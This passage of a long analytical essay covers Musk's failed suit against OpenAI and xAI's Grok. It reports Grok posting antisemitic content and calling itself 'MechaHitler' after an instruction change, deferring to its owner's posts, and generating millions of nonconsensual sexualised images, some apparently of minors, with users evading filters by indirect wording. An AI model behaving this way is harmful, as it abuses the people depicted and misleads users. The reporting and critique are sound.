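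The timing mattered because OpenAI was trying to convert fully into a for-profit company and would have to compensate the nonprofit for giving up control. A public offer set a minimum for what that control was worth. CNN (2025) noted that Musk could raise the price at little cost to himself, and Obsolete's *Why Did Elon Musk Just Offer to Buy Control of OpenAI* called the bid an attempt to disrupt the restructuring. When Kantrowitz (2025) suggested to Toberoff that Musk had no real interest in buying, Toberoff answered, "That's completely wrong."

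The bidders soon told a court that they would withdraw if OpenAI halted the conversion (Siegler, 2025). Musk's defenders can say that someone who cared about the charity, and not about owning it, would do the same. A higher price would also have helped the nonprofit. But it would have hurt OpenAI's investors and slowed a competitor, and if the offer had succeeded, xAI would have helped control its largest rival. The bid is consistent with both principle and sabotage, so it adds less to the case against Musk than his conduct in 2017. The jury heard little that could settle the matter because the judge struck testimony about the bid's funding (Lopatto and Field, 2026).

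His behaviour just before the trial is more revealing. About three weeks beforehand, he asked for any award to go to OpenAI's charity, according to Public Notice's *Musk aims to kneecap OpenAI with Altman trollsuit*. OpenAI called the change a "legal ambush" meant to recast his public story, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Accuses Musk of ‘Ambush’ as $100 Billion-Plus Trial Looms* (2026). A request made that late is weaker evidence of selflessness than the same request would have been in 2024. Two days before the trial, he also contacted Brockman about a settlement. When Brockman rebuffed him, Musk replied that Brockman and Altman would be "the most hated men in America" by the end of the week, The Ringer (2026) recounts. That reply is hard to read as anything but grievance, which Olson had attributed to him two years earlier.

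### The verdict and the appeal

The trial lasted three weeks. On 18 May 2026 the nine jurors began deliberating at 8:30 a.m., and by 10:23 they had unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. The jury was advisory, so its finding did not bind Judge Gonzalez Rogers, but she said substantial evidence supported it, adopted it at once and dismissed the case.

The deadline for suing under a statute of limitations generally starts to run when the plaintiff knew, or should have known, about the conduct he complains of. For breach of charitable trust, Musk had three years. DevTake gives the earliest cut-off date in the case as 5 August 2021, exactly three years before he filed the federal suit. The jury found that he knew of OpenAI's restructuring plans as early as 2021, according to Ars Technica's *Elon Musk took too long to sue OpenAI, jury unanimously agrees* (2026). Both this claim and his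 claim of unjust enrichment were late. According to Field (2026), the claim that Microsoft had aided the breach then failed because it depended on one of the others.

The verdict form shows that the jurors answered only the questions about timing. They did not have to decide whether a charitable trust existed or whether Altman and Brockman had breached it, because the suit would have been late even if all of Musk's allegations were true. The verdict is therefore not evidence about whether OpenAI kept to its mission, and it neither supports nor undermines Olson's column. Lee (2026) observed that nobody will know whether the jury believed Altman when he called himself a truthful person.

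Both sides overstated the outcome. Savitt told reporters that the jurors had found the lawsuit an "after-the-fact contrivance" to sabotage a competitor, but nobody had asked them about Musk's motives. The jury's finding fits Olson's suspicion but doesn't prove it. Musk knew by 2021 and sued only after founding a rival, which raises the question of what changed. He complained that he had lost on "a calendar technicality", which fairly describes what the jury decided. He also wrote that there was "no question" that Altman and Brockman had stolen a charity, but the court never found that they had.

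Reports disagree about how much Musk was seeking. *The humiliating cross-examination of Elon Musk* (Legum, 2026) gives $134 billion, which Public Notice attributes to Musk's own valuation. *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) gives $150 billion, which Michigan Public treats as an upper limit. The court never had to choose between the figures because the verdict came during a hearing on remedies.

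Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, because the decision set a precedent for looting charities, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. Gonzalez Rogers suggested that he would struggle, because the question of when he learned of OpenAI's plans is a factual one, and appeals courts rarely overturn factual findings supported by evidence. News outlets had reported no ruling on the appeal by early December 2026. OpenAI writes on its page about the dispute that "the court has affirmed" the verdict, which probably refers to the trial judge's acceptance of it. MLex's *xAI appealing dismissal of trade-secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) covers a Ninth Circuit appeal in a separate case, in which xAI accuses OpenAI of taking its trade secrets.

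## Grok in public use and Musk's claims about safety

Olson begins her column of 7 January 2026 with Julie Yukari, who had posted a New Year's Eve photo of herself on X, in a red dress with her cat. Other users tagged Grok and asked it to undress her, and within hours AI-made nude images of her were circulating on X, "without her consent and without consequences", Olson writes. She considers Grok the most disturbing of the mainstream AI tools, citing a flirtatious female avatar in its app that strips on command, a "sexy" chatbot mode, and the thousands of photos of women that people on X had asked it to "nudify".

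Vicens and Satter (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok AI floods X with sexualised photos of women*, had told Yukari's story four days earlier, but reported that users asked Grok to strip her down to a bikini. The result was still a sexualised fake made without her consent, but Olson's "nude" may be too strong, and the distinction can matter in law. From May 2026, American platforms had to remove nonconsensual intimate images within 48 hours of a complaint. According to Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses*, it was unclear whether that rule covered bikini pictures.

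Olson had written about the avatar before. *‘Oh, Ani!’* (2025) describes a flirtatious, manga-style girl, one of two companions xAI had just added to Grok, and compares the companions' lack of restraint to Musk's. Olson also mentions a plush toy called Grok in an article on AI companions, but it appears to be a different product.

Olson already doubted the industry's safety rhetoric in 2023, when *We should worry more about AI’s creators than AI itself* treated warnings of extinction as partly marketing and partly a way to avoid scrutiny. In November 2024 she still thought Musk's own fear was sincere. She was much harsher two months later, after Donald Trump repealed Joe Biden's order asking major AI companies to share safety test results with the government. Musk, by then a close ally of Trump, did not object, and *Musk’s abrupt silence on AI concerns is deafening* concluded that his priorities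 were political capital and his own business interests. His silence is fair evidence of what he will use his influence for, though it reveals little about what he believes.

### What Musk says about safety

Musk's oldest claim is that advanced AI could destroy civilisation. He signed the pause letter of March 2023 for that reason, and in September he told US senators that AI was a double-edged sword (Edgerton, 2023, *Elon Musk tells senators AI is a double-edged sword*). By then he was building AI himself, having incorporated X.AI in Nevada in March, shortly before the letter appeared.

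Musk also has a theory of how to make AI safe. When he launched xAI in July 2023, he said the best approach he could think of was a "maximally curious" AI that tried to understand the universe. He expected such a system to favour humanity because a universe with people is more interesting than one without them. An obvious gap in the theory is that curiosity might give an AI a reason to preserve some humans but not to respect what they want, just as a researcher can find an animal fascinating and still keep it in a cage.

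Musk also said, in a deposition for his suit against OpenAI, that Grok was safer than ChatGPT, and cited the absence of suicides linked to Grok. The claim appears in The Daily Perspective's *Musk's Safety Claims Against OpenAI Undercut by Grok's Own Record* (2026), an AI-written summary of TechCrunch reporting. Families have sued OpenAI over suicides they link to ChatGPT, so the comparison had some basis. But it covered only one kind of harm, and ChatGPT had far more users.

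By August 2026, Musk had a new argument for building AI quickly. SpaceX had just bought Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, for $60 billion. Musk told its staff that AI would inevitably become impossible for humans to control, so SpaceX's AI division had to build it before other companies did, according to Landymore (2026), in *Elon Musk Just Said Something About AI That's Literally Incomprehensible*. Landymore objects that it hardly matters who builds AI first if nobody will be able to control it.

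The argument makes more sense alongside the theory about curiosity. If people can't control a very capable AI, its original goals matter more, and Musk thinks he knows which goals to give it. However, he seems to have put it differently to Cursor's staff. According to Pearl (2026), in *Not 'Used to Losing'*, he told them that Tesla and SpaceX were dominant while xAI had "fallen behind", and that he wasn't used to losing. Both accounts rely on a report in The Information based on five anonymous sources.

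### Antisemitic posts and a late safety report

Over the 4 July weekend in 2025, xAI added a line to Grok's instructions telling it to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". Grok then posted antisemitic comments and invoked Hitler, as Czopek (2025) recounts in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*. It also called itself "MechaHitler". On 8 July, xAI said it was removing the posts and had acted to stop Grok from publishing hate speech. It added that it was "training only truth-seeking", according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025).

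xAI apologised a few days later and gave a fuller explanation. It blamed an update to the code that ran the bot on X, which had been live for 16 hours and contained outdated instructions. These told Grok not to worry about offending people who were politically correct, and to match the tone of the posts it was answering. When extremists wrote to it, it answered in kind. The company said the underlying language model was not responsible.

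That account is plausible, since a few lines of instructions can greatly change a chatbot's behaviour. xAI deserves some credit for publishing Grok's instructions, which let outsiders see the line about political incorrectness. But the account doesn't explain why nobody caught the problem before the bot went live to millions of people. In *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), which Senator Hickenlooper's office published, senators asked what safety testing the company completed before public updates and requested an answer by 11 August.

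Techdirt's *Twitter Is Dead, X Is Elon’s Personal Propaganda Platform* (2025) describes how the programmer Simon Willison also found that week that Grok searched for Musk's posts before answering his questions about controversial subjects. Willison suspected that nobody had instructed Grok to do this, and that it did so because it had information about who owned it. Even so, a system that searches for its owner's opinion first is a poor example of truth-seeking, which Musk had offered as his main protection against dangerous AI.

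xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July, the day after it began deleting the antisemitic posts, without a safety report. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic criticised the omission publicly. xAI published a report in August, covering the model's willingness to help with harmful requests, its tendency to deceive, and its knowledge of subjects such as biological weapons. It went on to publish reports for later models, including Grok 4.1 that November. The practice therefore improved, although a report that comes out six weeks late can't help anyone judge whether the release was wise. Nor would a report on a language model necessarily have revealed the trouble that came next, which involved editing photographs.

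### The flood of sexualised images

Fifteen consumer groups had anticipated some of these problems in August 2025, when they asked officials to investigate Grok Imagine, xAI's image and video generator, which an xAI employee had said could "do nudity". It was then a separate app that made it somewhat difficult to use real photos, according to Consumer Federation of America's *Renewed and Updated Request for Investigation and Enforcement into Grok* (2026). In late December, X removed much of what had made this difficult. Any user could now ask Grok to alter a photo already on the network, including by removing the clothes of people who had never agreed, as LexisNexis explains.

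Grok was soon receiving about a hundred public nudification requests a minute, according to The Economist's *Elon Musk’s Grok AI is under fire for nude deepfakes*. That would be 6,000 an hour, which fits the "thousands of photos per hour" that Waite (2026) reported in *Is it possible to escape getting ‘undressed’ by Elon Musk’s AI?*. The best-known count comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, which estimated that Grok made 3 million sexualised images between 29 December and 8 January, including 23,000 that appeared to show minors. That total is roughly 190 images a minute over eleven days, a higher rate than The Economist's. Plaintiffs in a class action cite the group's figures, according to Law360's *Grok Makes Child Abuse Images For XAI's Profit, Victims Say*.

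The group extrapolated from a sample, and "sexualised" is a much broader category than "nude". The total also doesn't show how many of the images depicted real people who had not consented. Musk sued the group in 2023 over its research on hate speech on X, but a court dismissed the suit. Even if the estimate is several times too high, the scale was extraordinary. One of the largest forums for sexual deepfakes had 43,000 videos of 3,800 people at its peak, according to an article in the records of the U.S. House of Representatives (2026). Videos take more work than still images, but the forum took years to collect them.

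Grok's place inside X made matters worse. Lawfare notes that experts had expected people to make such images mostly with open-source models and share them privately, but Grok posted them in public replies that anyone could repost. Grok also had looser limits than its competitors. According to The Economist, it would strip a real person to their underwear in an image, which ChatGPT would refuse to do.

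Olson's comparison with other mainstream tools therefore holds up well for sexual images of real people. Whether Grok is the most disturbing tool overall depends on which harms count most. Someone more worried about chatbots and suicide could reasonably name ChatGPT, as Musk did.

### xAI's restrictions and the official response

Musk treated the trend as a joke at first. On 2 January he wrote that he couldn't stop laughing at a picture of a toaster in a bikini, according to the Wikipedia article *Grok sexual deepfake scandal*. Masnick and Bode recall that he also had Grok put his own head on a picture of Ben Affleck in a bikini, and called the result "perfect". He exposed only himself this way, but gave the feature a great deal of publicity. He later warned that people who used Grok to make illegal material would "suffer consequences", and described calls to restrict it as an attempt to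 "suppress free speech".

On 9 January xAI limited image generation on X to paying subscribers. On 14 January Musk said he knew of "literally zero" naked underage images made by Grok. The denial was narrow, since much of the complaint concerned children in bikinis or underwear. The same day, xAI announced that Grok on X would no longer put real people in revealing clothing. But verified users could still make such images, as could anyone using the separate app or website, according to *Grok sexual deepfake scandal*. On 15 January Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, sued xAI over fake images of herself. The company countersued, alleging that she had broken its terms of service, Futurism reports.

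Later tests suggest that the restrictions helped but left gaps. InternetUA's *Grok створює сексуалізовані діпфейки попри обіцянки xAI* (2026) reports that in June 2026 WIRED found dozens of sexualised images and videos, some of them photorealistic fakes of famous women. Users had got around the filters with indirect descriptions. SmarterArticles' *Unveiled by a Prompt* (2026) recounts that in October a Guardian reporter asked Grok to remove a woman's dress from an AI-generated picture. Grok refused, then offered a "less explicit version" that might show underwear. A single exchange about a woman who doesn't exist is weak evidence of how often Grok would comply with such requests.

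Governments reacted within days. Malaysia and Indonesia temporarily blocked Grok, and authorities in Britain, India and the European Union began inquiries. According to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI*, the state's attorney general told xAI to stop creating or helping to distribute the images. More than twenty other attorneys general, including those of Republican-led Idaho and Kansas, asked how xAI would delete existing images and let X users stop Grok from editing their photos, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *Attorney General Nessel Demands Action from xAI* (2026). The participation of Republican-led states makes it harder to dismiss the reaction as a partisan attack on speech.

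According to InternetUA, Canada's privacy commissioner reached a preliminary view that xAI may have broken federal law by failing to build in safeguards from the start, and had not yet seen evidence that the new limits worked. Fedorczyk (2026) makes a similar argument in *Chatbot-driven sexual abuse?*, that companies have to design such protections into a product and can't simply add them later. SpaceX told prospective investors in May that it had set aside $530 million for legal complaints, including some about Grok.

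Several American city and state governments have since sued. Insurance Journal (2026) reported that Baltimore sued in March, accusing xAI of promoting Grok as a safe, general-purpose assistant for ordinary people. Virginia and Oregon followed on 23 November. Virginia alleges that the companies removed standard safeguards to push a "lagging product". It cites published instructions that told Grok to "assume good intent" and said that words such as "teenage" did not necessarily mean underage, according to KSL's *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*. Virginia also says that restricting the tool to subscribers only made the abuse profitable.

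New Mexico went further on 1 December and named Musk personally in an 83-page complaint, as Willis reports in *New Mexico sues Elon Musk, xAI over Grok images of children* (2026). The state says Grok produced dozens of sexualised images of adults and children who live there, and that the companies ignored years of warnings, according to MadRobot's *New Mexico sues Elon Musk and xAI over Grok child abuse images* (2026). The state also says some of the warnings came from employees and testers. Bot Mutiny's *New Mexico Sues Musk and xAI Over Grok* (2026) points out that the state's announcement doesn't date these warnings.

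No court has ruled on these allegations. The Virginia and Oregon complaints draw heavily on news reports, so they add less independent evidence than a reader might assume from their number. The company, which now calls itself SpaceX Super Intelligence, responded to the two states by calling such images abhorrent, blaming "bad actors" for misusing the tool, and saying it had acted promptly to tighten protections. In July it had sued one of its users over child abuse material made with Grok. Some users plainly committed crimes, but this defence doesn't explain why competing products refused the same requests.

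### Commercial interest, fear and free speech

Olson's columns since 2025 suggest a commercial and political explanation, that Musk talks about danger when it suits him. There is a fair amount of evidence for this. He asked others to pause while he was setting up a competitor, and in his deposition he compared his product favourably with a rival's on safety. He also had a business reason to keep Grok's limits loose. Sexual and other adult uses made up "well over half" of its traffic, according to a report that Bell (2026) describes in *The most popular Grok feature is, apparently, exactly what you think*.

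But Musk warned about AI for years before he had an AI company, and he has sometimes supported rules that went against his own interests. In August 2024 he backed SB 1047, a California bill that would have imposed safety duties on large AI developers, including xAI. His support for the bill is hard to see as marketing alone.

He may instead be frightened and convinced that he has to compete anyway. This fits his reasons for founding OpenAI as a counterweight to Google and what he reportedly told Cursor's staff. It could also explain a rushed launch or a late safety report, but it explains the image tool less well. xAI would not have lost much ground in a race to build superhuman AI by refusing to undress strangers in images, and its competitors refused while staying ahead.

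Musk may instead mean something different by safety. If the main danger is an AI trained to lie or to enforce approved opinions, refusals and filters look like part of the problem. This would explain the instruction about political incorrectness and his complaint about free speech in January. Olson (2024) had already argued against this view, warning that treating efforts to reduce racial and gender bias in AI as "censorship" could make the technology less fair. It is also a poor defence of nudification, since a fake picture of Yukari in a bikini reveals no truth and expresses no opinion.

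These explanations can all be partly true. Musk is probably interested in AI because he fears extinction, and in a hurry because of competition. His dislike of restrictions may explain why Grok in particular had so few.

Grok's failures can't show what Musk privately believes about extinction, because a person can sincerely fear that AI will kill everyone and still be careless about women's photographs. A single failure doesn't prove indifference either, since careful companies also release products that go wrong. A company's response once it knows about a problem is better evidence. Musk was joking about the bikini pictures on 2 January, but xAI didn't announce a ban until 14 January, and the ban didn't cover its own app. This response shows that Musk gave these harms a low priority.

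Evidence of what Musk knew beforehand would be more telling. According to Indicator, CNN reported that the episode followed a meeting at which Musk expressed frustration with the restrictions on Grok's image and video tools. If he ordered staff to loosen them after they had warned him, he accepted the flood of images in advance, but it looks more like negligence if the warnings never reached him. The state lawsuits could force xAI to hand over messages that would show whether he was warned, much as Musk's own suit led to the disclosure of Brockman's diary.
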